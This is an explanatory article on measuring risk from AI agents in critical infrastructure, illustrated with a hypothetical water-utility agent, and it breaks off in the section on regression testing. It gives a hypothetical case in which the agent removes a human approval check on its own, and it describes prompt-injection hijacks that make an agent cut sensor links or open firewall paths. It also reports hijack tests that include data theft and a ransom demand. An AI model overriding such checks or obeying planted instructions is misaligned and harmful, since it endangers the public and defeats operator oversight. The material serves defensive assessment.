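# Risk metrics for AI systems in security-critical deployments, and how far cybersecurity testing carries over

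## What a risk metric measures and how security testing works

A risk metric for an AI system is a number that represents how likely the system is to cause or enable a harmful event, how bad that event would be, or both. "AI system" here means a model together with the software, data, tools, permissions and people around it. Risk metrics matter most where such a system connects to a power, water or telecommunications network, because a failure there can hurt people who have never used the AI. Cybersecurity specialists have tested these networks for decades. A fairly new question is how many of their tests still yield a meaningful number when applied to a language model that can change settings.

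In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that US infrastructure operators are adopting AI in core operations, such as managing the energy grid and protecting communications networks, faster than they can guard against the risks. They see a repeat of the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. They write that a model failure at a bank may send a customer an unneeded fraud alert, while the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility may cut off power and water. They also expect AI to displace staff gradually, which would leave fewer chances for anyone to step in.

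It is harder to tell how far this has gone. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that agents (AI systems that act through tools, such as by running commands) already manage complex tasks in nearly every critical infrastructure sector, but "complex tasks" could mean anything from drafting reports to switching equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, give a more cautious picture in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps and switches. The agencies mostly find small predictive models close to that equipment, used to spot anomalies or forecast maintenance, while language models are typically further away, in the business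 network. Pearce's *Autonomous networks are one thing* (2026) reports that telecommunications operators are deploying agents to analyse network data, identify faults and recommend actions, and that letting the agents carry out those actions unaided is the longer-term ambition.

A hypothetical example, slightly ahead of that practice, illustrates the concepts. A water utility runs a network-operations agent that reads alarms, maintenance tickets and supplier bulletins. The agent can change firewall and router settings on its own, but a human operator must approve any order to a plant controller, such as an order to start a pump, before the agent sends it.

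### Hazard, threat and risk

AI researchers often use "hazard", "threat" and "risk" interchangeably. Khlaaf (2023) criticises this in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* because the fields that coined the terms distinguish between them. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, with or without an attacker. At the illustrative utility, one hazard is that operators can no longer see the water level in a storage tank. A threat is a possible event, usually caused by an adversary, that harms a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. For example, someone might read or alter data without permission, or make it unreachable. Risk combines the likelihood of a harmful event with its severity, and can only be given a value for a stated system, setting and period.

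In security practice, a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, such as an unpatched program or a password that nobody changed. The attack surface is the set of places where an attacker could get at the system. For an ordinary server, these are mostly its network connections and the people who log in. The agent's attack surface also includes every ticket and bulletin it reads.

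### Safety and security

Khlaaf defines safety as preventing a system from harming the people, property, and natural environment around it, and security as preventing adversaries and other outside conditions from harming the system. An assessor therefore asks different questions about each. CISA and ASD's ACSC use "safety" more narrowly, to mean physical safety around equipment that can injure people or damage property.

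At the illustrative utility, a security failure can become a safety failure in a few steps. An attacker gets a misleading instruction into a supplier's bulletin. The agent reads the bulletin and changes a router setting, which takes down the link that carries readings from the storage tank. So far this is a security breach, with a loss of integrity (the setting) and availability (the link). But the operators are now running the pumps on an old reading. If the tank empties and a hospital loses its water, the breach has become a safety event. The approval rule did not prevent this because the agent never sent an order to a controller.

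The same tank can empty without any attacker. The agent might misread a legitimate ticket and cut the same link. It might also work exactly as designed and block suspicious-looking traffic that happened to carry the tank readings. Khlaaf stresses that a system can meet its specification and still do harm, so meeting the specification doesn't prove that the system is safe.

Khlaaf argues that where harm is the main concern, a safety assessment can absorb the security one by treating each threat as a type of hazard, an approach known as security-informed safety. Starting from the hazard suits infrastructure well, because what matters to the public is whether the water runs. But it leaves the assessor with an awkward mixture of causes, because accidental misreadings occur at some rate in ordinary work, while an attacker looks for one bulletin that succeeds and then sends it again.

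Attackers can sometimes reach physical plant through an office network. CISA (2024) described an assessment of a US infrastructure organisation in which its testers compromised a domain controller, the server that manages accounts across a network, and then a human-machine interface, a dashboard for operational technology.

### Scans, penetration tests and red-team exercises

A vulnerability scan is an automated search for known flaws. The US standards agency NIST describes the procedure in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, published in 2008 and still in force. The scanner identifies the operating system and main applications on each machine and compares them with a database of known vulnerabilities. It then lists the matches, missing patches and faulty settings, usually with a risk level and advice on fixing each one. Scans are quick and cheap, but they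 raise many false alarms and assess each weakness separately, even though several minor ones together may create a serious vulnerability. The risk levels can also mislead. In NIST's example, a scanner rates a file server as a moderate risk because it sends passwords unencrypted, but the organisation uses it as a public server with no passwords.

In a penetration test, people attack the system under rules and goals agreed with its owner. They gather information about the target and then try to exploit what they have found, often chaining several weaknesses to get further than any one of them would allow. Each success tends to reveal new targets, so the testers repeat the process. A successful exploit proves that a flaw exists, whereas a scan only flags one that may exist. The owner receives a report that describes the vulnerabilities, gives a risk rating and recommends fixes. The test can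 also show how skilled an attacker would need to be. It takes a lot of expert labour, and NIST warns that it can damage systems or knock them out, which is a serious drawback when the system supplies drinking water.

A red-team exercise tests the whole organisation, not just its machines. NIST's glossary defines it as a simulated attempt, under realistic conditions, to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. The exercise also tests whether defenders notice the attack and how they respond. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, the full advisory on the 2024 assessment, therefore covers both the team's attack path and the defenders' activity, and draws lessons from both. Most of the output is narrative, but some is numerical. In another advisory, CISA explains that its red team measures potential dwell time, meaning how long an intruder could remain on the network.

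In AI, "red-teaming" usually has a narrower meaning than in cybersecurity and refers to a search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Khlaaf objects to this use of the term, arguing that such a search explores the harm a model might do but reveals nothing about an organisation's readiness for an attack. When a vendor says it has "red-teamed" an agent, readers should therefore ask which kind of red-teaming it did.

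### Agent hijacking

In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent will read, and the agent carries them out. A sentence in a supplier's bulletin can be enough, and it won't match any signature in a scanner's database. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from CAISI, the AI evaluation centre at NIST, traces the problem to how developers build agents on language models. The model generally receives the developer's trusted instructions and the outside material needed for the task as one combined input, with no firm boundary between them.

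Security engineers have dealt with this confusion of instructions and data before, in SQL injection. An attacker types a database command into a web form that expects, say, a surname, and the database runs it. The fix is to send the command and the surname to the database separately, so that it can never interpret the surname as a command. This removes the cause of the problem, and SQL injection is now rare in websites. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no equivalent fix exists for language models. A model predicts the next token (a short piece of text) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes instructions from other content. Developers can label the outside material or train the model to prioritize its real instructions, but these measures only make attacks less likely to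 succeed and don't strictly separate instructions from data.

David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with privileges that an outsider can coax it into using on the outsider's behalf. He says prompt injection may "never" be fully mitigated, which is an expert's judgement about current models and doesn't prove anything about future ones. Still, an assessor can hardly plan on full mitigation, so on this view it is prudent to assume that a hijacked agent does as much damage as an attacker who holds its tools directly. At the illustrative utility, anyone who can insert text into a bulletin then counts, in the worst case, as someone who can edit the firewall.

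For SQL injection, an assessor can check whether the developers applied the fix and, if so, record the flaw as closed. Hijacking has no fix that would close it, so the assessor has to find out how often it succeeds and what happens when it does.

### Four numbers that people call metrics

Much confusion about AI risk comes from mistaking one kind of number for another. The table shows four kinds, with illustrative values for the utility's agent.

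| Number | Illustrative value | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability score | The agent correctly diagnoses 92% of the faults in a benchmark | What it does when a ticket contains hidden instructions |
| Test result | Testers hijack it in 6 of 200 attempts | What each hijack would have cost the utility |
| Severity score | 8.1 out of 10 for a flaw that lets a bulletin trigger a firewall change | Whether anyone is likely to use the flaw against this utility |
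| Risk estimate | A 2% chance per year that a hijack leaves a district without water for six hours | Whether the utility should accept that |

A high capability score may indicate lower or higher risk. A more capable agent probably makes fewer mistakes, but an attacker who hijacks it also gains a more capable tool.

Test results come closer to measuring risk, but CAISI's experiments show that they aren't enough on their own. The centre tried to make an agent perform five malicious tasks. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and the worst was emailing out a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand. The average attack success rate (successful attacks divided by attempts) was 57%. That average gives the mildest and worst tasks equal weight, and the rates for individual tasks were well above and well below it.

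Severity scores have the opposite weakness because they rate the flaw and largely leave out the deployment. The best-known is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Khlaaf points out that such scores grade individual vulnerabilities and do not model threats to a system's design as a whole, and that the literature on threat scoring finds the results subjective. NIST's public file server is a small example of the same problem.

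Only the risk estimate combines likelihood and severity for a particular deployment. Khlaaf follows traditional safety practice and multiplies the two into a single index for each hazard. This index can hide important differences. A one-in-ten chance of losing the tank readings for an hour and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing them for a hundred hours give the same product, but few utilities would be indifferent between them. Likelihood is also harder to estimate than severity. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the band called "occasional" runs from one in a thousand to one in ten, a hundredfold range, and Khlaaf treats the probability of failure in AI systems as an open problem. The risk estimate is therefore the number a utility's managers most need but also the least well supported, and assessors have to build it from the other kinds of evidence.

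### What makes a metric usable

A usable metric counts a defined event, such as "the agent changes a firewall rule that protects the plant network, without a valid ticket", which two testers can both look up in a log. Testers asked to count "unsafe behaviour" will count different things because the term is too vague. Khlaaf illustrates the precision needed with a requirement from automated driving, that the vehicle must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

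The count also needs a denominator, and the choice of denominator can change the result substantially. When CAISI repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The agent was just as strong, but its output varies between runs, so an attacker who can easily retry is more likely to succeed at least once. Unless a report states the number of tries, readers can't tell which of these rates its percentage represents.

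The measured rate also has a margin of error. Six hijacks in 200 attempts is 3%, but a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 6%. Even that range holds only if the 200 attempts resemble the attacks the utility will face. If the testers used old attacks that the model's developers had already seen, the true rate is probably higher, and the testers will not discover this by making more attempts of the same sort.

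Lastly, someone has to be ready to act on the number. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe a fictional operator that is considering AI to predict failures in an industrial generator. The operator sets its requirements before it recommends the technology. For example, the system should detect potential failures 30 days ahead, and gathering the data must not take up more than 80% of network bandwidth. An engineer can measure the bandwidth and reject a system that exceeds the limit. Another requirement is that erroneous alarms be "rare", but nobody can reject a system on that basis until someone decides how many alarms a month are too many. The illustrative utility could likewise decide, before any testing, that if its agent's hijack rate is above 1%, an operator must approve firewall changes as well. A result of six in 200, or 3%, would then make that approval mandatory.

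## Defining the system, its operating limits and the losses that matter

The illustrative utility's 1% limit on hijacks means little until everyone agrees on which system the testers attacked. A vendor could test the language model alone in a laboratory, but the utility runs it with a firewall account, a feed of supplier bulletins and two operators on the night shift, and this larger system could leave a district without water. An assessor therefore starts by listing the parts of the system, the conditions it should work in and the losses the utility won't accept. The assessor then works back from those losses to hazards and threats, and decides which attackers the testers will play.

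### Listing the parts, permissions and connections

The inventory covers components, data sources, permissions and connections. The illustrative agent's components include the model, the software that passes text to it and runs its commands, and the operators who approve orders sent to the plant's controllers. For each data source, the assessor notes who can write to it. Only staff can open a ticket, for example, but anyone who gets into a supplier's mailing system can send a bulletin. The connections include the link to the vendor's servers, if the model runs there.

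In its *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, the US Department of Defense (DoD, 2025) asks system owners to define the system and its security objectives as early as possible. They identify the mission, the types of information the system will handle and how that information moves through its life cycle, then use the answers to set objectives for confidentiality, integrity and availability. They also draw a boundary around the system and evaluate the connections that cross it. If the AI system interacts with anything outside the boundary, a written agreement must set out the interaction and the authority for it, partly so that defenders don't mistake the system's activity for an attack.

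DoD grants the authorisation to operate to the infrastructure that hosts a model, not to the model by itself. The evidence from the model's own assessment goes into the file for the whole system, and a named official then accepts or refuses the remaining risk. A water utility may have no such official and, if so, should appoint one before testing starts.

An example involving permissions shows why the boundary has to be this wide. Suppose the illustrative utility's IT staff set up the agent by copying a network engineer's account. Nobody remembers that this account can also change settings on the gateway that enforces the approval rule for controller orders. The agent receives a legitimate ticket to clear the errors holding up work on a pump. It finds that the approval check is producing the errors and exempts the pump from the check. The next faulty order reaches the controller without approval,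 and the pump runs dry and breaks.

Suppose the assessor had tested only the model, by giving it 200 tickets and marking the commands it wrote. Two commands are wrong, including the exemption, so the error rate is 1%. The rate would be the same if the utility had properly restricted the agent's account, but the gateway would then have rejected the exemption command and the pump would still be running. The model-only test gives the same result for the harmless deployment and the dangerous one because they differ only in the account's permissions. The inventory should therefore list everything the agent's accounts can do, including what nobody intends them to do.

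### Writing the operational design domain

An operational design domain is a written description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. The idea comes from automated driving, where a car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe on city streets or in snow. Khlaaf proposes that assessors write one for every AI system.

Khlaaf argues that the harm a model can do depends on what people use it for. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses and associated risks that evaluating its overall risk becomes "intractable". Most audits avoid this problem by testing the model's general properties without specifying a use. Khlaaf would first define the limits of each intended use and then assess each one separately, because the same risk may have different sources and consequences in different applications. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a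 particular design against particular airworthiness requirements rather than certifying a generic vehicle. Khlaaf wrote in 2023 with models such as GPT-3 in mind, and her argument is stronger now that models can do far more.

Testing a model on its own is still useful. A model that readily obeys instructions hidden in documents is likely to be a liability at both a bank and a utility, so an assessor can use that finding as evidence in both places, although it isn't yet a risk estimate for either.

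A more serious objection is that some risks only appear across many uses. MITRE's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023) gives the hypothetical example of an exploitable flaw in a foundation model (a general model that many products rely on) used by dozens of industries. If twenty utilities run agents built on such a model, and each assesses its own agent and accepts a 2% annual chance of an outage, none of them has assessed the chance that all twenty fail in the same week. Someone with a wider view, probably a regulator or the model's developer, has to assess that.

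Khlaaf's template for the domain has headings for the application, the people involved, the attack surface, the legally protected characteristics of people the system might harm, and the assets at stake. Assessors have to consider every heading, even one that doesn't look risky. The heading for people is especially useful at the illustrative utility. Khlaaf warns that a vague role for the human in the loop can hide risks, and lists possible roles such as correcting errors, providing accountability and adding friction. An operator who is there to catch bad orders needs current tank readings and enough time to think, but the same written approval rule could also describe one who is there only to sign the form and has neither.

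For the illustrative agent, the domain might read as follows:

- The agent handles tickets about network faults and supplier access. It does not schedule maintenance or answer customers.
- It reads alarms from the utility's own monitors, tickets from staff accounts, and bulletins from suppliers on a fixed list.
- It makes at most ten firewall or router changes an hour, and sends orders to plant controllers only after an operator approves them.
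- It works only when two operators are on shift and tank readings are arriving on both the main and the backup link.
- During a storm alert it gives advice and changes nothing.

Some of these limits are easier to enforce than others. Software can count changes and block any after the tenth, but deciding whether a ticket is "about a network fault" takes judgement, and the agent itself will often make that decision.

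### Naming the losses

MITRE's main advice is to define unacceptable consequences before deciding whether to use AI for a critical function and how much effort to put into securing it. On that view, the utility should have written its list of losses before it bought the agent. An assessor who arrives after the purchase can still write the list, but will find it much harder to recommend against using an agent for that function.

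MITRE bases its method on a 2013 US executive order, under which officials and infrastructure operators identified the organisations where a cyber incident could be catastrophic. The equivalent for AI is to identify the sectors that depend on it, the functions it enables there, which of those functions would do the most damage if disrupted, and finally the hardware and software behind them. The cutoff could be based on lives lost, economic damage or the loss of functions vital to the country. MITRE concedes that any such cutoff is partly arbitrary and recommends reusing the government's existing thresholds for consistency.

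That is reasonable advice for a regulator, but a utility can't easily follow it. The government restricts access to some of those thresholds, and a national threshold would probably be too high anyway, since a town losing its water is not a national emergency. The example utility has to set its own threshold, such as 5,000 homes without water for six hours. MITRE's advice on scenarios is easier to adopt. An afternoon with the plant's engineers may be enough to develop them, because they can be rough as long as they show whether the damage would reach the threshold's order of magnitude.

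DoD and MITRE differ on which security property tends to come first. DoD calls confidentiality and integrity "often the primary security objectives" for AI systems, with availability as a further requirement. MITRE expects critical infrastructure to rely mostly on availability and integrity, and counts confidentiality only where an attacker could use leaked information to cause a catastrophe. The two positions are mostly compatible, because DoD leaves the exact ranking to each system's mission. MITRE's order fits a water utility better, since a stolen map of the network matters mainly because of what the thief could do with it.

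### Working back to hazards and threats

A hazard analysis starts from each loss and looks for the conditions that could lead to it. This avoids a problem that Khlaaf identifies in techniques from hardware safety, such as failure modes and effects analysis, which examines a system part by part. Engineers can support that technique with measured rates of random failure in physical components, but software fails because of its design. Software can also cause harm when every part works as designed, as when the illustrative agent blocks suspicious-looking traffic that carries the tank readings.

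In Khlaaf's template, each hazard gets a row listing its source, the event that triggers it, the people and assets it affects, and its possible consequences. The assessor adds a risk rating and recommended fixes, rates the risk again once the fixes are in place, and repeats this until no undesirable risk remains. In one of her examples, a self-driving vehicle accelerates out of control without any attacker being involved, because a calculation error puts "not a number" where the planning software expects a speed limit.

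Threat modelling then identifies ways someone could cause a hazard on purpose. It belongs within the hazard analysis because Khlaaf counts threats as a type of hazard, and because an assessor who starts with attackers will miss the speed-limit error. The threat model can also change the conclusions of the hazard analysis. The utility's engineers may have dismissed the loss of both tank links as too unlikely because the links rarely fail together by accident, but a hijacked agent could cut both in the same minute.

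The table applies this to the illustrative agent.

| Unacceptable loss | Hazard | Threat | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 homes have no water for six hours | Operators cannot see the level in a storage tank | A hidden instruction in a supplier's bulletin makes the agent cut both links that carry the readings | Share of hijack attempts that cut both links, and the time operators need to get the readings back |
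| A main pump breaks and takes weeks to replace | An operator approves a harmful order to a controller | A hijacked agent proposes the order and gives a false but plausible reason | Share of harmful orders that operators approve |
| Staff must run the plant by hand for a day or more | The firewall lets outside traffic reach the plant network | An attacker gets the agent to open a path and then uses it | Share of attempts that open a path, and how long each path stays open |
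| Customers drink water that fails a safety limit | Chlorine readings stop reaching the control room | None needed: the agent misreads a valid ticket and blocks the sensor's traffic | Wrongful blocks per 1,000 ordinary tickets, and the time until someone notices |

A hijack rate alone isn't enough to fill any of the four cells in the last column. The figure for the broken pump depends on the operators as well as the agent, so testers have to show people realistic orders to measure it. The figure for unsafe water has a different denominator from the others. A team that tests the agent only under attack won't learn how often it blocks a sensor during ordinary work.

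US agencies now treat losses without an attacker as a separate subject. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take, and these actions compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The agencies now use "super intelligence" (SI) for what their earlier documents called artificial intelligence. They wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say the practices may also apply to those that deploy such agents.

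The pump exemption described earlier would arguably qualify as a control incident, because the agent removed a human check without being asked. The blocked chlorine sensor is harder to classify. If the agent stayed within its rules but misread the ticket, it malfunctioned without defeating any control. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) uses a broader category that covers malfunctions and unintended actions alongside attacks and misuse. A utility should adopt the broader category, because either kind of incident can leave customers with unsafe water.

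### Choosing the attackers

Assessors can't usefully say whether an attack is possible until they specify the attacker. NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy on 9 November that gives them a vocabulary for doing so, and is taking comments until 18 December. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when they occur, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The draft concentrates on attacks on agents and includes a new index for them.

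The previous edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, spells out the categories. For generative models, the attacker may want to disrupt a service (availability), make the system produce what the attacker wants (integrity), extract restricted information (privacy) or get around the owner's restrictions on use (misuse). Capabilities describe what the attacker controls:

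- *Training data control* means adding or changing examples from which the model learns.
- *Query access* means sending prompts to the model.
- *Resource control* means changing documents or web pages that the model will read while it works.
- *Model control* means changing the model's parameters.

An attacker's knowledge of the system can range from everything ("white-box") to little or nothing ("black-box"). White-box tests assume an unusually well-informed attacker, and Vassilev and colleagues justify them as a way to examine the worst case. They explain that attacks that work on generative models also work on agents, with the added danger that a hijacked agent can run code or send data out of the network. They described security research on agents as still in its early stages, which helps to explain why the new draft gives agents much more space.

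These categories let the illustrative utility describe its attackers precisely enough for testers to imitate them. One attacker is a stranger who has broken into a supplier's mailing system and wants to interrupt the water supply. The stranger has resource control but almost no knowledge of the agent. Another is a former contractor whose ticket account still works and who remembers which requests the agent readily carries out. The contractor also has resource control but knows much more about the agent, so a test that imitates only the stranger would probably underestimate how often attacks succeed.

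An attacker could also have tampered with the model before the utility received it. The utility's testers would have difficulty detecting this and may have to rely on evidence from the vendor. Leaving this attacker out of the tests is defensible as long as the assessor records the omission. Otherwise, a manager may assume a low hijack rate covers every kind of attack.

Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary, and do not recommend how much risk to accept. An assessor who used their categories as a complete list of what can go wrong would omit the bottom row of the table. This is a practical reason to keep the threat model inside the hazard analysis, as Khlaaf advises.

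### When the uses change every week

This work takes time, and it assumes that the agent's job stays the same until the assessor finishes. Suppose the illustrative utility's staff let their agent handle requests from a new group of contractors one week and connect it to the spare-parts system the next. Soon afterwards, the vendor replaces the model. Khlaaf's rule requires an assessment for each new intended use. If each assessment takes six weeks and changes continue at this pace, each will be out of date by the time it is finished.

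Separate assessments can also miss risks that arise when systems are combined. An agent that reads outside bulletins but only writes summaries can do limited damage, and so can one that edits firewalls but reads only tickets from trusted staff. If the utility merges the two, a stranger who can alter a bulletin may be able to edit the firewall, even though both original assessments were correct. Khlaaf asks assessors to consider how the headings in her template interact, but only within one application at a time.

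An agent can leave its written domain without anyone changing a setting. A car's sensors can detect rain, but nothing comparable alerts the utility when staff start adding "and check the pump schedule while you're there" to their tickets.

A partial remedy is to tie the domain to permissions and data sources, since an administrator has to change those and the change leaves a record. The assessor would then revisit the hazard table when the agent gets a new tool, a new source of outside text or a new model, but not when it gets a new type of ticket that uses the same tools. Each revision should mostly involve the threats and measurements, because the losses will hardly ever change. People need water whatever the agent's duties are. This is a good argument for starting with losses, as MITRE recommends. The remedy still fails when the agent is bad at a new type of ticket, because its error rate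 can rise while its permissions stay the same.

DoD acknowledges that AI systems may change continually during operation. Adding a model to an approved system typically doesn't require a new authorisation, but a change in the system's risk posture should. DoD also requires a review of security controls at least once a year, but a yearly review is far too infrequent for an agent whose duties change weekly. DoD is working towards continuous authorisation, which depends on constant monitoring. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and it presents the proof as support for continuous monitoring and updating.

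The utility could monitor more simply by having someone read a random sample of 50 tickets each week and count those that fall outside the written domain. If the count rises from one to ten, about a fifth of the agent's tickets are of a kind it was never assessed on.

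## Which cybersecurity tests apply to AI and which need changing

Once the losses, operating limits and attackers are written down, the assessor has to choose tests. Reusing the tests that security teams already run takes less work than inventing new ones, but each relies on assumptions about ordinary software. Testers usually expect a program to respond to the same input in the same way every time. They also expect a flaw to be in a particular place in the code, where a patch can remove it, and they expect to be able to count the cases they need to cover.

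Most of the illustrative utility's agent meets these expectations reasonably well, because the firewall, the approval gateway and the program that runs the agent's commands are ordinary software. The language model does not meet them. According to Khlaaf, a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so engineers can't work out its behaviour from its design. The same test can therefore work well on one part of the agent and fail on another.

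### Component inventories and vulnerability scans

A vulnerability scan relies on each flaw having a location. If one copy of a library version contains it, so does every other copy.

Scanning still works for the software around the model, and it is a good place to start because an attacker who can log in to the utility's gateway doesn't need to attack the model. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written by a committee advising the Air Force, says that traditional threats, such as software vulnerabilities and insiders, "frequently dominate" the ones that AI introduces.

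The inventory has to grow, though. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) describes a method from Sandia National Laboratories, a US weapons laboratory. Sandia's assessors follow the data from the sensors to the final output and note which machine-learning libraries the system loads. They check those libraries and their dependencies for known vulnerabilities. They also look for crude ways to subvert the model, such as replacing the saved model file or editing the configuration file that sets the threshold for an action. A scanner that only compares version numbers could miss both, so the utility's inventory should include a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file, the agent's standing instructions and its settings. If the vendor hosts the model, the utility may only be able to record the version name the vendor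 reports.

Scanning the model itself for a tendency to obey planted instructions doesn't work. A scanner relies on catalogues such as Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives each publicly known flaw an identifier. Spring and Householder (2021) used a thought experiment to explore how vulnerability management would have to change if flaws in machine learning also received CVE identifiers. An entry for agent hijacking would be of little use, because it would match almost every language model on the market. The utility would learn that its agent can in principle be hijacked, which it should already have assumed.

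*Securing AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says that defenders can often confirm a software flaw is present without exploiting it, but that this seems less true of machine-learning systems, which are more likely to be tailored to their users. For example, a tester has to plant an instruction to find out whether an agent obeys it.

### Penetration tests

In ordinary software, a single successful exploit is usually enough to prove that a vulnerability exists. The tester writes down the steps, and the owner repeats them and gets the same result. Success is also obvious, because the tester now has a password or a file that should have been out of reach.

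Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that counting only compromised accounts and machines is too narrow a measure of a successful attack. In their example, an AI assistant sorts security alerts, and an attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves. The assistant then downgrades a serious incident and never passes it to an analyst. The attacker has stolen no credentials and broken into no server, so a tester using the narrow measure would find nothing to report. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would count a penetration whenever an attacker with stated, realistic abilities can make the AI behave in a way that violates an objective of the system, whether by breaking into a server or by other means.

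Their test starts from the objective and works backwards, taking each element from the hazard table. At the illustrative utility, the objective might be that tank readings always reach the control room on at least one link. A router change by the agent could defeat that objective, and an outsider could prompt the change through a supplier's bulletin. The testers therefore define failure as the agent cutting both links, then plant bulletins in a test copy of the system and watch the router log.

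Allahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish five results, which would look like this for the utility's agent:

- *Confirmed penetration:* planted bulletins make the agent cut both links, often enough to establish the attack.
- *Conditional penetration:* the attack works only under certain settings, for example when the agent can edit both routers in one session.
- *Behavioural susceptibility:* the agent copies the planted text into its summary but changes nothing that matters.
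- *Non-security failure:* the agent misreads a valid ticket and blocks the chlorine sensor, with no attacker involved.
- *No observed penetration* by the attackers the testers imitated.

The blocked chlorine sensor could be the most dangerous of the five findings, but it falls outside the question the testers set out to answer, so they should pass it back to the hazard analysis.

Repeatability is the other problem. If a planted bulletin works 3% of the time, a tester who tries it once has a 97% chance of missing the flaw. After 100 tries, that chance falls to about 5%. *AVISE* (2026), a paper presenting a framework for testing the security of AI systems, cites a review which found that most security tests for language models still treat each run as an isolated event. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend that testers record the number of trials, success rate, model version, prompts, retrieved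 material and tool permissions. Without those details, nobody can tell later whether a fix worked or the agent happened to behave differently.

The proposal includes a worked example but no experiment, so it isn't yet clear whether testers who follow it find more problems. It also depends heavily on the list of objectives. If the utility omits safe chlorine levels, a tester can corrupt the readings without violating any listed objective.

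### Red-team exercises

A red-team exercise relies on intrusions leaving traces that defenders could recognise. But a hijacked agent uses its own account and permissions, so its changes can look like ordinary work. David C advises organisations to log enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full inputs and outputs. Attackers will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early warning. The utility should set up this logging before the exercise. Otherwise, staff will miss activity because it wasn't recorded, and the exercise won't show whether they could have recognised it.

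The exercise also needs a mixture of skills that few teams have. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 69 papers about cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported pre-engagement planning, scanning, vulnerability analysis or an attack on conventional software. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what working teams do, especially as companies keep many exercises private. Still, a utility that hires one kind of team should ask who will do the other kind of testing.

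Cyber red teams also agree on rules of engagement with the host organisation in advance. These rules set the scope, the attackers to imitate, the actions that are off limits and the legal protection for the testers. Sinha and colleagues find AI red teams much less consistent about such agreements. For the illustrative agent, one rule should forbid planting any bulletin that could reach the live pumps.

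*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) distinguishes red teaming a model from red teaming the wider system, including its users and environment. A vendor can red team the model without visiting the utility, but red teaming the system has to involve the operators on the night shift.

### Fuzzing and coverage

Fuzzing means sending a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes. Testers can't try every input to a serious program, but its code has a finite number of lines and branches, and coverage is the share of these that the tests have run. Coverage matters because a test can't reveal a bug in a line it never ran. Many fuzzers also use coverage to choose new inputs, by keeping the inputs that reach new code and altering them further.

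Researchers have tried to find an equivalent for neural networks. In the simplest version, neuron coverage, a neuron counts as covered once any test pushes its output above a chosen threshold:

coverage = neurons that exceeded the threshold at least once ÷ all neurons

If a test suite activates 640 of a model's 1,000 neurons, its neuron coverage is 64%. Newer versions of this metric measure groups of neurons, for example how strongly the outputs within a layer vary together.

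*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage measures on five language models and four tasks to see whether inputs that cause errors raise coverage more than inputs with harmless noise added. The difference was 0.32%. Almost any new input activates new neurons, and inputs that cause errors apparently do so because they are new. Using coverage to guide the generation of new tests produced slightly more inputs that caused errors (4.56% more according to the abstract, 3.35% according to the introduction).

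The measures were better at gauging variety. They tracked the diversity of the test inputs in 26 of 33 configurations, and the spread across categories in 30 of 33. A tester can therefore use coverage to notice that 200 bulletins are much alike. High coverage doesn't mean the tester has found the dangerous ones, and Ren and colleagues call the measures "largely a placebo" for that purpose. They worked with older models such as BERT and GPT-2, which are far smaller than those of late 2026, so the exact figures may not carry over. Measuring a larger model would also take more computation, and a utility that rents its model from a vendor can't see the neurons.

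Fuzzing still works for AI with two changes. A hijacked model doesn't crash, so testers need another signal that something has gone wrong, such as an unauthorised entry in the firewall log. They should also vary the meaning and wording of a bulletin, because random characters will mostly produce nonsense. Testers can measure coverage by counting combinations of data source and action. The illustrative agent reads alarms, tickets and bulletins, and can change the firewall, change a router or propose an order to a controller, which makes nine combinations. A report can state how many attempts the testers made at each, so that readers can easily spot a gap to fix, such as no attempts to propose a pump order through a ticket. Even if testers try all nine combinations, an unlimited number of wordings remain untried.

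### Patches and regression tests

When developers find a bug in ordinary software, they change the faulty code and then run a regression test. The test repeats the old attack to check that it no longer works, and repeats the old tasks to check that the software can still do them. Passing each check once is often enough.

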